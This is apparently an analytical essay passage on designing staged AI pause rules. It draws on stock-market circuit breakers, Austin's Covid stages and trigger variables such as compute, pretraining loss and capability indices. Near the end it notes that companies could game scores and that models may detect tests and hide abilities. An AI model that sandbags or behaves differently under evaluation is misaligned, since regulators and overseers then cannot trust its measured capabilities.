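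A European study, *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018), examined 3,271 short trading interruptions on two major exchanges and found no magnet effect. Near the threshold, trading became less aggressive, the number of trades fell and volatility declined. Falling prices reversed slightly before the interruption.

The exchange published some of the thresholds in Clapham's sample and kept others secret, and the results were the same for both. This counts against the magnet effect, which requires traders to know roughly where the threshold is. It also suggests that traders weren't slowing down in response to the threshold, because they slowed down just as much when they couldn't see it.

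### Why the findings conflict

Sifat and Mohamad list 33 empirical studies, of which 21 found a magnet effect and 12 did not, but they consider the evidence far from conclusive. The count is also weaker evidence than it looks. For example, it includes Goldstein and Kavajecz as a positive finding despite the doubts in their paper. Studies of the same country also contradict each other. The disagreement remains even with better data. The effect appears in 14 of the 21 studies that used prices from within the day and in 7 of the 12 that used only daily prices.

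The length of the restriction probably explains part of why the results differ. A trader who can sell again in a few minutes has little to fear from a halt, while one who must hold shares overnight could lose a great deal. This explanation fits the laboratory closures, the second halt of 1997, Taiwan's daily limits and Europe's short interruptions. It does not fit the survey's positive result for Nasdaq stocks between 2010 and 2014, when pauses were short, or its several negative results for Chinese stocks with daily limits.

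Traders' alternatives matter for a similar reason. Researchers find the effect less often in futures than in shares, and Sifat and Mohamad note that a futures contract usually has close substitutes. A trader who can sell a similar contract elsewhere loses less when trading stops in one market.

The hardest problem is telling whether the threshold attracts the price or the price was already heading there. A researcher who studies only days on which the price hit the threshold will always find that it moved towards the threshold, because other days are not in the sample. Measuring the distance to the threshold on every day avoids this bias, but before the first US halt of a day, that distance is just 7 percent minus the fall so far. Markets tend to become more volatile when they fall, with or without a rule, so the effect of a nearby threshold can look much the same in the data as the effect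 of a large fall.

The best way to test this is to compare market falls toward a threshold with similar falls that had no threshold. Jian and colleagues did this for Chinese index futures, comparing the four trading days in January 2016 when China had a market-wide circuit breaker with an earlier period that had a large fall but no circuit breaker. Sudden price jumps became more likely near the threshold only while the rule was in force, although ordinary volatility stayed stable. The comparison is cleaner than most, but four days under a new and unfamiliar rule are a small sample.

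The evidence makes the magnet effect believable where a halt is long and traders have no good alternative, but gives much less reason to expect it before a short halt. Even where people clearly hurried, as in the markets run by Ackert and colleagues, the damage was sometimes small.

### Whether AI developers have the same reasons to hurry

None of these studies concerns AI, so the case for a magnet effect in AI development depends on whether companies would have similar incentives. People hurry to act before a restriction applies when they can see the threshold coming, the restriction would hurt them a lot, and they are able to act early. Their hurry brings on the restriction sooner only if it also moves the trigger variable towards the threshold.

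AI companies would know when they were approaching a published threshold. Each would have its own test results, often before any regulator did, but would have to guess how close its rivals were.

An AI pause would also cost far more than a trading halt. Suppose a rule stops new training runs for 30 days once a model crosses a threshold, and a company thinks there is a 40 percent chance that this will happen before it can begin its next run. Its expected delay is 12 days, so it gains by starting early only if rushing sets it back by less than that. If the pause lasts 90 days, the expected delay is 36 days, and the company will accept a much larger setback from rushing. If the pause has no fixed end, the expected delay has no clear upper limit. On this reasoning, a graduated rule is most likely to cause a rush just before its last and harshest stage.

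Starting early is harder for an AI company than for a stock trader, who can sell within a second. A training run needs chips, data and months of preparation, and a company that starts six weeks early misses six weeks of improvements in its methods. Rushing is therefore unattractive before a short pause, but before a long one, a company might accept a worse model now because the alternative is no new model for a year. It might also cut safety tests to save time. That harm has no real equivalent in the stock market, where a hurried seller only gets a worse price.

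The fourth condition depends on whom the rule binds. In a stock market, each sale lowers the index that can halt trading for everyone, and no ordinary trader controls the outcome. But an AI company largely controls whether its model crosses a threshold. If crossing it restricts only that company, the company has a reason to stay just below the threshold, like the traders who hold back to avoid causing a halt, and to delay the test or hide the result.

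If one company's crossing restricts the whole industry, the incentives are much more like those in Subrahmanyam's model. Each company fears that a rival will cross first and trigger the pause before it can start its own run. All of them therefore have a reason to start sooner, and their runs bring the crossing closer. A designer who worries mainly about a rush should therefore prefer thresholds that bind one company at a time, although these make it more tempting to conceal a crossing.

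AI companies can also lobby to raise a threshold, which traders cannot do in the middle of a crash. Some of the pressure that leads traders to sell early might therefore lead AI companies to lobby early.

### Rushes ahead of other rules

Outside financial markets, people have rushed to beat a restriction over months and years, which is closer to the timescale of AI development. The clearest study concerns the US Endangered Species Act, which can forbid landowners to cut trees where a protected species lives. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael, 2003) examined more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990. The red-cockaded woodpecker, a protected bird, nests in old pines. The closer a plot was to known woodpeckers, the more likely its owner was to cut the trees, and the younger the trees were when cut. Some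 owners evidently harvested their pines before the trees were old enough to attract the bird and a ban on cutting, which destroyed habitat the law was meant to protect.

The woodpecker study has a comparison group, which most research on trading halts lacks, because plots far from the birds faced less risk of a ban. It also shows that a rush can happen without a crowd, since each landowner acted alone, over years, and without fear that the neighbours would sell first.

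Chip purchases ahead of US export controls are a closer case to AI. In August 2024, Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stockpiling advanced memory chips from Samsung because they expected new American restrictions, which followed that December. The companies had warning, faced a restriction of unknown length and could store the chips, so they had nearly every reason to buy early.

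In both cases, people did early what a rule would later forbid, which is enough to weaken a pause even if it doesn't trigger one. Neither case is a full magnet effect, because cutting a pine kept the restriction away from that plot, and there is no sign that the stockpiling itself caused the export controls.

Standing limits have no capability threshold to rush towards, but they do have a starting date. If Congress announced in January that a cap on research computing would begin in July, companies would have six months to run their largest experiments. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to rush by applying the cap to work already under way, or by covering every model whose training began after the announcement.

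The AI pauses of 2026 do not test this, because neither OpenAI's pause in September nor Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run gave rivals a published threshold to race towards. A proper test would need the dates of training runs and chip orders before and after a rule was announced, and a comparison group of companies that the rule did not cover. The records of computing use that Dean and Larsen want companies to keep would supply much of this information.

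### Designing for less of a rush

The market evidence suggests several ways to weaken the incentive. Short early stages with fixed end dates are less threatening to companies than an open-ended stop, and a throttle is less disruptive than a halt because some of the restricted work can continue. Some theorists would also let officials decide when to stop, so that nobody could plan around an exact threshold, but this would give up the predictability of a fixed rule. The case for secrecy is weaker. Clapham found no difference between published and secret thresholds, though only for short interruptions, and a company can't prepare safeguards for a threshold it doesn't know.

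Magnani and Munro found that their circuit breaker helped when players learned something useful during the freeze and did harm when they did not. If Amodei is right that researchers can learn far more from today's models than from those of 2023, a pause now is more likely than one then to be worth some rushing beforehand.

A designer should also expect forecasts to predict the crossing too late. Chen and colleagues warn that prices will reach a circuit breaker sooner than data from before it existed suggest. If AI companies respond to a threshold in the same way, they will cross it sooner than a forecast based on their progress before the announcement predicts. A regulator who needs a year to prepare the first restriction would have to allow for the possibility that the announcement shortens the time available.

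## How many stages, and how far apart

A graduated rule needs enough room between its thresholds for one restriction to take effect before the next applies. In January 2016 China's stock exchanges introduced a circuit breaker with thresholds only two percentage points apart. The market crossed both thresholds on each of two days in one week, and the regulator withdrew the rule after four trading days.

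### China's circuit breaker

The exchanges published draft rules in September 2015, after the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, had fallen 45 percent in three months. A 5 percent move in the index, up or down, would stop trading for 30 minutes, and a 7 percent move would stop it for the rest of the day. The exchanges received 4,861 public comments, according to their own account in Mondo Visione's *Shanghai Stock Exchange, Shenzhen Stock Exchange, China Financial Futures Exchange Issue Rules* (2015). The most common complaint was that 30 minutes was too long, so the exchanges cut the first halt to 15. Other people warned that the market might hit the two thresholds in succession because they were so close. They suggested a single threshold, thresholds of 6 and 8 percent, or a wider gap.

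The exchanges kept the thresholds at 5 and 7 percent. They replied that their choice was restricted because a price limit already stopped any one stock from moving more than 10 percent in a day. The index therefore couldn't move more than 10 percent either, so both thresholds had to be below that. They had also studied 11 years of prices and found few moves of 7 percent. But there was no market-wide halt in those years, so fear of one couldn't have affected how people traded.

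The rule took effect on January 1. HKEX's *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016) records the first halt, on the first trading day of the year, and Jian and colleagues give the later times.

| | Monday, January 4 | Thursday, January 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Index down 5 percent, trading stops | 1:12 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
| Trading resumes | 1:27 p.m. | 9:57 a.m. |
| Index down 7 percent, market closes for the day | 1:33 p.m. | 9:58 a.m. |
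| Trading time between the halts | About 6 minutes | About 1 minute |

The market had opened at 9:30 that Thursday, so people could trade for only about 13 minutes all day. By then share prices had fallen 12 percent in Shanghai and 15 percent in Shenzhen since the end of December, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland. That night the regulator suspended the rule. Its spokesman said the circuit breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good, according to Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016). The regulator also admitted to a "magnet effect" in a statement reproduced in translation in Langer's *Kina lemper på handels restriktioner for aktier* (2016). The Shanghai index rose about 2 percent that Friday.

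There were other reasons for Chinese shares to fall that week. A ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire, and many private funds had contracts that forced them to sell once the fund's value dropped below a set level. *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?*, a Shanghai Daily column on Shine, noted that the Shanghai index had lost almost 6 percent in late November with no circuit breaker in place.

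The American record still suggests that the narrow gap did damage. In October 1997 the US thresholds of 350 and 550 points came to about 4.5 and 7.1 percent of the Dow, much like China's, and the market reached the second threshold after only 24 minutes of trading following the first halt. Under the present thresholds of 7 and 13 percent, the index has never reached the second. It lost 9.5 percent on March 12, 2020, so a second threshold at 9 percent would have closed the market that day. Across the two countries, the first threshold was hit on three days when the gap was two or three percentage points and on four days when it was six. The market went on to the second threshold on all three of the narrow-gap days and none of the others. Seven days in different markets can't prove much, but the pattern matches what the Chinese commenters had predicted.

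### What the studies of China can say about spacing

Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, ran more than 150,000 regressions on over 30 million trading records for individual stocks around the Chinese halts. They found that prices tended to fall further as the market approached a threshold, even after accounting for ordinary momentum and single-stock price limits. The effect was larger before the 7 percent threshold than before the 5 percent one.

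That could be evidence against close spacing or against a long closure, because the 7 percent threshold lay just beyond a halt that had already frightened people and also closed the market until the next day. A wider gap would address the first problem, and a milder second stage would address the second. The bank Nomura proposed something like a milder stage at the time, in which people could keep trading after a crossing, but only at the price where the circuit breaker had taken effect. Thirty million records can't separate the two explanations, because they all concern four halts under one rule. Nobody tried thresholds of 5 and 9 percent, or a second halt of 15 minutes.

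*Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* uses 2015 prices to reach the opposite conclusion, that there was no magnet effect between the two thresholds. The CSI 300 was more than 5 percent from its previous close in 33 separate spells that year, totaling 1,767 of about 60,000 trading minutes. While the index was between 5 and 7 percent from that close, it showed no significant tendency to keep moving in the same direction.

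This conclusion doesn't follow, because China had no market-wide circuit breaker in 2015, so nobody was rushing to trade before one triggered. The result is more useful as a baseline. If the Chinese market did not ordinarily keep falling towards 7 percent after it had fallen 5 percent, momentum alone is a weaker explanation for the two slides of January 2016. But a designer needs to know the share of days with a 5 percent fall on which the index also reached 7, because a volatile market can move two points without any trend from minute to minute. The paper also argues that the thresholds were not too low, because the index spent so little time beyond them. But one minute beyond a threshold is enough to cause a halt, so the number of crossings matters more than the time spent beyond the threshold.

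Other research on the same week mostly supports Xiang and Lu. Li, Hou and Zhang (2021), in *The impacts of circuit breakers on China's stock market*, found that the rule drew both the index and individual stocks downward. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts made trading take longer to settle on a price and increased volatility. Jian and colleagues also found a magnet effect, but they left out all prices after each 5 percent halt, so their result covers only the approach to 5 percent.

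Thresholds from separate rules can also fall close together. Wong, Kong and Li (2020), in *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits*, studied a small group of stocks that rose to their daily price ceilings during the crash. By one measure, the pull of the ceiling was six times as strong when the index came within 3 percent of a market-wide halt. An AI company subject to its own framework, a state law and a national rule might likewise reach three thresholds within a few weeks, even if the thresholds within each are sensibly spaced.

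### Austin's four stages

Public health offers a better worked example of how to choose thresholds. In spring 2020, Austin, Texas, needed a rule for tightening and relaxing its Covid-19 restrictions. Yang, Sürer and colleagues designed one with city officials and hospitals, and describe the process in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (2021). The trigger variable was daily new Covid-19 hospital admissions, averaged over a week. The rule had four stages: blue, yellow, orange and red. Blue meant that masks and distancing were recommended, and red meant an order to stay at home.

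The team simulated the epidemic 300 times and searched for the lowest-cost thresholds that kept intensive-care patients within the city's 331 beds in at least 95 percent of the runs. They assumed that a day in each stage cost ten times as much as a day in the stage below. They also required the city to stay in a stage for at least two weeks, so that the rules would not change too often. The resulting thresholds were 10, 20 and 120 admissions a day. The team then compared this design with others over the following year.

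| Design | Strictest stage begins at | Median days in strictest stage | Chance of running out of intensive-care beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four stages, thresholds found by the search | 120 admissions a day | 14 | 2.7 percent |
| Two stages (yellow and red only) | 90 admissions a day | 65 | 1.7 percent |
| Thresholds based on France's system | Covid-19 patients in 60 percent of intensive-care beds | 39 | 38 percent |
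| Thresholds proposed at Harvard | 25 new cases a day per 100,000 people | 42 | 0 percent |

The orange stage spared the city about seven weeks of staying at home but added one percentage point of risk. Without it, the city would have had to choose between a rule that was too weak and one that closed nearly everything. The thresholds are also very unevenly spaced. Admissions had to double to move the city from yellow to orange, but rise sixfold to move it from orange to red. An orange day was a tenth as burdensome as a red one, so it made sense to stay in orange for as long as the hospitals could cope.

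In October 2020 the hospitals cut their estimate of available beds from 331 to 200, and the team lowered the thresholds for orange and red. Austin entered the red stage, which had the strictest restrictions, on December 23 and stayed there for 48 days. Intensive-care numbers peaked at just below 200 on January 12, which was 20 days after the red stage began, so a slightly higher threshold might have triggered the restrictions too late.

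The method is hard to copy for AI because it depends on knowing what each stage does. Yang and colleagues used months of Austin's hospital records to estimate how much each stage slowed the virus, but nobody has measured how much a waiting period or a compute cap slows an AI company. The tenfold cost was assumed, and a different ratio would have moved the thresholds. But AI also has a delay between crossing a threshold and feeling the effect, and that delay is easier to work out.

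### Overshoot

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a ten-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimated that time horizons double about every 3.6 months.

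Suppose a regulator uses time horizon as the trigger variable. After a model crosses the threshold, officials have to confirm the result, hear the company's objections and issue an order before the restriction takes effect. During that delay, the time horizon is multiplied by 2^(delay ÷ doubling time). If the delay is six weeks, or about 1.4 months, and the doubling time is 3.6 months, the time horizon grows by about 30 percent, since 2^(1.4 ÷ 3.6) is about 1.3.

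| Delay before the restriction takes hold | Time horizon multiplies by |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.1 |
| 6 weeks | 1.3 |
| 3 months | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 3.2 |
| 1 year | 10 |

Suppose one threshold is at 40 hours and another at 50. If the regulator takes six weeks to act after a company's models reach 40 hours, the models will be at 52 by then. Both restrictions are due at once, as in Shanghai, and the milder one is never tried alone. If the second threshold were at 100 hours, the models would take almost five months to get there from 40, which would leave more than three months under the first restriction. If that restriction also doubled the doubling time, that period would be nearly seven months.

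Infrequent testing makes the overshoot worse. If evaluators test every three months, a company may cross the threshold just after a test. The total delay could then reach about 4.4 months, and the models could reach 93 hours before anyone restricts them.

This limits the number of stages. Suppose serious danger begins at 640 hours, a figure invented for the example. Thresholds at 40, 100 and 250 hours would each leave room for the longest delay, since models at 250 hours would reach only about 580 by the end of it. A fourth threshold at 625 would be useless, because models would pass well beyond 640 during even a six-week delay. A designer who wanted more stages would have to test more often or decide faster.

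The arithmetic assumes smooth growth, but companies release models one at a time, and a single model could skip a stage. Equal multiples of task length may also not be equal increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a person 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If difficulty also barely rises across some range of longer tasks, models could cross two well-spaced thresholds at almost the same time.

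Uncertainty about a model's time horizon is a bigger problem when stages are close together. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent however he treated the human timings. But a consistent error in those timings, as large as the usual differences between people, would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in March 2026, before METR introduced harder tasks, the best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. A regulator with thresholds at 10, 20 and 40 hours could not have said which ones the model had crossed. Regulators can therefore estimate how many months apart two thresholds lie, but cannot reliably tell which stage a model is in today.

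### False alarms

A regulator could respond to this uncertainty by acting whenever a model might have crossed a threshold. That would catch more dangerous models but also restrict more harmless ones. The ratio between the two depends heavily on how rare dangerous models are, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a company has a 2 percent chance in any month of holding a dangerous model, and a test catches 80 percent of dangerous models but also flags 5 percent of safe ones. Of 10,000 such months, 200 would involve a dangerous model and 9,800 would not. The test would raise 160 correct alarms and 490 false ones, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be correct.

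A second test greatly changes the result. The table assumes that both tests are equally accurate and that their errors are independent.

| Condition for an alarm | Dangerous months caught, out of 200 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 160 (80 percent) | 490 | 25 percent |
| Both tests agree | 128 (64 percent) | About 25 | 84 percent |
| Either test is enough | 192 (96 percent) | About 956 | 17 percent |

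With five companies, a single test would cause a false alarm about every four months. Requiring a positive result on both tests would reduce that to about one every seven years, but more than a third of dangerous models would pass. The regulator might catch them the next month, but by then the time horizon would have grown by about 21 percent at the rate of progress METR reports.

The weakest assumption here is that the two tests make errors independently. Tests that use similar tasks will tend to make the same mistakes, and a model that hides its abilities from one may hide them from the other. If the second test repeated half of the first one's false alarms, 245 false alarms would remain and only about a third of alarms would be real. A regulator would do better to combine different kinds of evidence, such as a capability test and a record of how the company already uses the model.

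### Which restriction belongs at which stage

No single alarm rule suits every stage. Waiting for both tests makes sense before an expensive restriction, while either test should be enough for a cheap one. An order might look like this:

| Stage | Evidence required | Restriction | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Either test raises the alarm | More frequent tests, fuller records of computing use, no release of the model as a downloadable file | Staff time and a delayed release |
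| 2 | A repeat of that test gives the same result | Waiting period before the model may help to build its successor | Researchers use an older model for some weeks |
| 3 | Both tests agree | Compute cap on capabilities research | Slower research across the whole company |
| 4 | Both tests agree at a higher threshold, and safeguards fail | No new training runs, and a stop to those under way | Idle staff and chips, and possibly a lost lead |

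More monitoring comes first partly because it improves later decisions. In the earlier example, testing monthly instead of quarterly would cut the longest delay from 4.4 months to 2.4, so the thresholds could be closer together.

The ban on downloadable files comes early for a different reason, which is that nobody can recall a file once people have copied it. The ban could cost a company a good deal, but the company can still release the file later if the alarm proves false. A designer therefore has to ask how easily people could undo the restricted act, as well as how easily they could lift the restriction. A stop in training is also reversible in a narrow sense, since engineers can resume from a saved copy, but the company can't recover the lost time.

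This ordering makes the rule more likely to last through false alarms. China's regulator abandoned its circuit breaker after two bad days, and Austin's officials delayed announcing their stricter thresholds because they feared losing public trust. A rule that stopped all training for three false alarms would probably not be in force for the fourth alarm, which might be real. Someone who expects catastrophe could still object that the ordering is too timid, because if a dangerous model might kill millions of people, a one-in-four chance that the alarm is real is more than enough to justify stopping at once. That is correct if we compare only the harm of stopping with the harm of continuing, but it leaves out the risk that false alarms will end the rule before a real one occurs.

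The argument is weaker if danger could arrive in a single jump, because the mildness of the early stages has no benefit when a model skips them. A regulator could let strong evidence trigger stage 4 directly, much as a 20 percent fall closes the American stock market no matter how fast it happens. The AI Futures Project's ladder would avoid the problem by starting with its bluntest restriction.

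## Can the trigger be measured, and can it be gamed?

A pause rule can work no better than the number that triggers it. Companies and researchers have suggested five variables that could trigger a pause in AI development. These variables differ in who can see them and how soon, and companies can distort all five, sometimes without breaking any rule.

| Trigger variable | Who can see it | How soon | Main weakness |
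|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, the computing power used to train a model | The company, and roughly whoever owns the chips | Before training starts | Better methods get more capability from the same computing power |
| Pretraining loss | The company | During pretraining | Leaves out reinforcement learning |
| Capability index, a combined score on many tests | Anyone for released models, only the company for internal ones | After training and testing | Imprecise, and the tests become too easy |
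| Share of computing power that goes to capabilities research | The company and its auditor | Perhaps every two weeks | The company can mislabel its work |
| Speed-up of AI research by AI | The company, and evaluators with access to its internal data | After months of study | Depends on judgements about causes |

### Training compute

Training compute is the easiest of the five to estimate. A common rule of thumb is six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The company knows this figure before training begins, so a regulator could act on it earlier than on any other variable.

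Training compute has become a poor guide to capability. California's law on frontier models covers those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less, including some that advanced the frontier. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he also said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. It expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most rivals, because it thinks it trains its models more efficiently.

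Lowering the threshold tenfold would offset only about two years of better methods, if the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate.

The disclosure is also a problem for treaties that would detect secret training by tracking chips, as the pseudonymous commenter backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*. About 13,000 H100 chips running at full speed for three months could perform 10^26 operations, and 1,300 could perform 10^25. Inspectors would have much more trouble finding the smaller cluster. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that McCandlish said "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest ones may still have used more compute.

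### How pretraining loss works

Pretraining loss avoids part of this problem because it measures the result of pretraining. If a company finds a more efficient training method, the model's loss falls even when the company uses the same amount of computing power.

To measure loss, engineers take text that the model did not see in training. At each position, they record the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is the average of −ln(probability). Taylor and McCoy's *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* defines perplexity as e raised to the power of that average. The table shows the calculation for two imaginary models and a three-token text.

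| | Weaker model's probability | −ln | Stronger model's probability | −ln |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 1/2 | 0.69 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| Second token | 1/4 | 1.39 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| Third token | 1/8 | 2.08 | 1/4 | 1.39 |
| Loss (average) | | 1.39 | | 0.92 |
| Perplexity | | 4.0 | | 2.5 |

A perplexity of 4 means that the weaker model was, on average, as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens.

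### Pachocki's case for loss

OpenAI's proposal for shared limits relies on an argument its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training a network to predict a very large body of data, and that the many other techniques mostly harness that intelligence. If he is right, a model's skill at prediction is the most direct measure of progress.

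He wants developers to compare their models by perplexity and agree on limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". They would promise not to cross a limit until they understood their models' behaviour better and had better tools for monitoring it. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that his essay, like OpenAI's later proposal, gave no level for the first limit.

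Loss has practical advantages too. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many tests have become obsolete. A company can also measure it during pretraining, which would give a regulator time to act before anyone had a finished model to misuse.

Pachocki backed the proposal with data that companies normally keep secret: the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, released in 2022, to below 0.8 for the newest models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

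The change in pace affects the time between stages. Suppose a regulator sets one limit at a loss of 0.80 and the next at 0.75. OpenAI would have taken more than two years to go from one to the other at the earlier pace, but would take less than four months at the recent pace.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured loss produced the sudden change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits that its sample of text was small. A regulator would need a larger sample to rely on differences of a few hundredths.

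### Kaplan's three drawbacks

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The most serious problem is that loss does not reflect anything a model learns in reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used to show this. The figures include scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

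| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss because they share a pretrained network. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* explains that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the network behind GPT-4o and improved them mainly through reinforcement learning. The 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 equal more than a year of progress at the frontier, but a limit on loss would not have detected any of it. A limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

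Anthropic used its own index to score a rival's models here, but the public version of the index gives a similar result. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists GPT-4o at 128 to 130, depending on the model version, GPT-4.5 at 137, and o3 at 147.

The next drawback Kaplan raises is that companies could game the number. He thinks a company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as strong, at almost no cost. This is possible because if a model gives a probability of zero to even one token in the test text, −ln(0) is infinite, and so is the average. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice a change that crude, but might miss a small one that kept the loss just above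 a limit.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lowest perplexity is not always the most accurate, because perplexity also rewards confidence.

The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining loss could make models less safe even if it slowed progress, because companies could turn to reinforcement learning to keep improving them. Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning is more likely to make a model pursue aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which it trains models. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that the company has evidence that faulty environments helped cause some recent incidents.

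Pachocki can partly answer this, because he proposed "other measurements" from the start. Kaplan's figures are evidence against a limit on loss alone, which neither of them wants. They also show that the trigger would have to rely heavily on the other measurements. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss changed little for almost three years after GPT-4 appeared, although its models improved enormously. Since GPT-5.3, pretraining has again contributed a great deal, so a limit on loss would restrict OpenAI more now than it would have in 2024.

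### How much a limit on loss would slow progress

Ivanov tried to estimate how much models improve when their loss does not. He studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Anyone can download these models, and they work through a problem before answering. He measured the perplexity of the pretrained network behind each one, then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from that perplexity and the model's release date.

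For models with the same perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models overall gained 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed perplexity was 52 percent as fast (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If this also held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

Ivanov is not sure that the estimate would hold. The leading companies keep their models closed, and they may gain more or less from reinforcement learning than open-weight developers do. His data also come from a period when nobody had capped perplexity, so developers had no special reason to move work away from pretraining. A cap would give them one, and progress could then exceed 52 percent of the old pace. He also did not account for the possibility of companies artificially raising their models' perplexity. The estimate is best read as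 a rough guide to how fast an honest industry would progress before adapting to the rule.

One of Ivanov's findings does support Pachocki. Critics had worried that OpenAI's figures look good only because it tested its models on code, which newer models train on more heavily. Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages and a mixture of other text, and the choice of text made little difference.

### Comparing loss between companies

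A shared limit also requires different companies' numbers to be comparable, and they currently aren't, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, each giving it a probability of 1/16. The first treats the word as a single token, so its perplexity on that word is 16. The second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4. The word's total probability is still 1/16, but the perplexity is 4.

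Taylor and McCoy show how to correct for this, and Ivanov made a similar correction. Choosing the test text is harder. OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own private data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. A public text would not solve the problem, because companies could train on it and lower their loss without improving their models. Under a cap this would hurt them, but it could happen by accident if they collected training data carelessly. An outside body could keep a secret sample of text written after the models' training data ends and run the test itself, but it would need access to the pretrained network, which companies guard closely.

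### Capability indices

A capability index covers what loss leaves out, because testers apply it to the finished model. Anyone can calculate it for a released model, but outsiders depend on the company's results for an internal model unless they have their own access.

Its first weakness is imprecision. Suppose a rule had set a threshold at 150 points in 2025. In Epoch AI's list up to that December, seven models from four companies had uncertainty ranges that included 150. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9 (range 146.6 to 152.6) and GPT-5.1 scored 150.3 (range 148.8 to 152.0), so a regulator could not have said with confidence that GPT-5.1 had crossed the threshold and Claude Opus 4.5 had not.

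Tests also become less useful as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI describes this happening to MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions published in 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent that year, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93 percent without cheating, and companies have stopped reporting the results. Adding harder tests can keep an index useful, but whoever chooses them then influences when a company crosses the threshold.

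Companies can game a test score in either direction. A company that wants customers trains its models to do well on well-known tests, which raises their scores above their real ability. A company that wants to stay below a threshold could leave out tools that would help the model, or test it with less time to think. Models also often detect signs that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

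### The share of computing spent on capabilities research

The share of computing power that goes to capabilities research measures effort, so tracking it doesn't require testing any model. It is the natural trigger variable for enforcing a compute cap, but it is less useful as a warning, because a company could double its models' abilities without changing the share.

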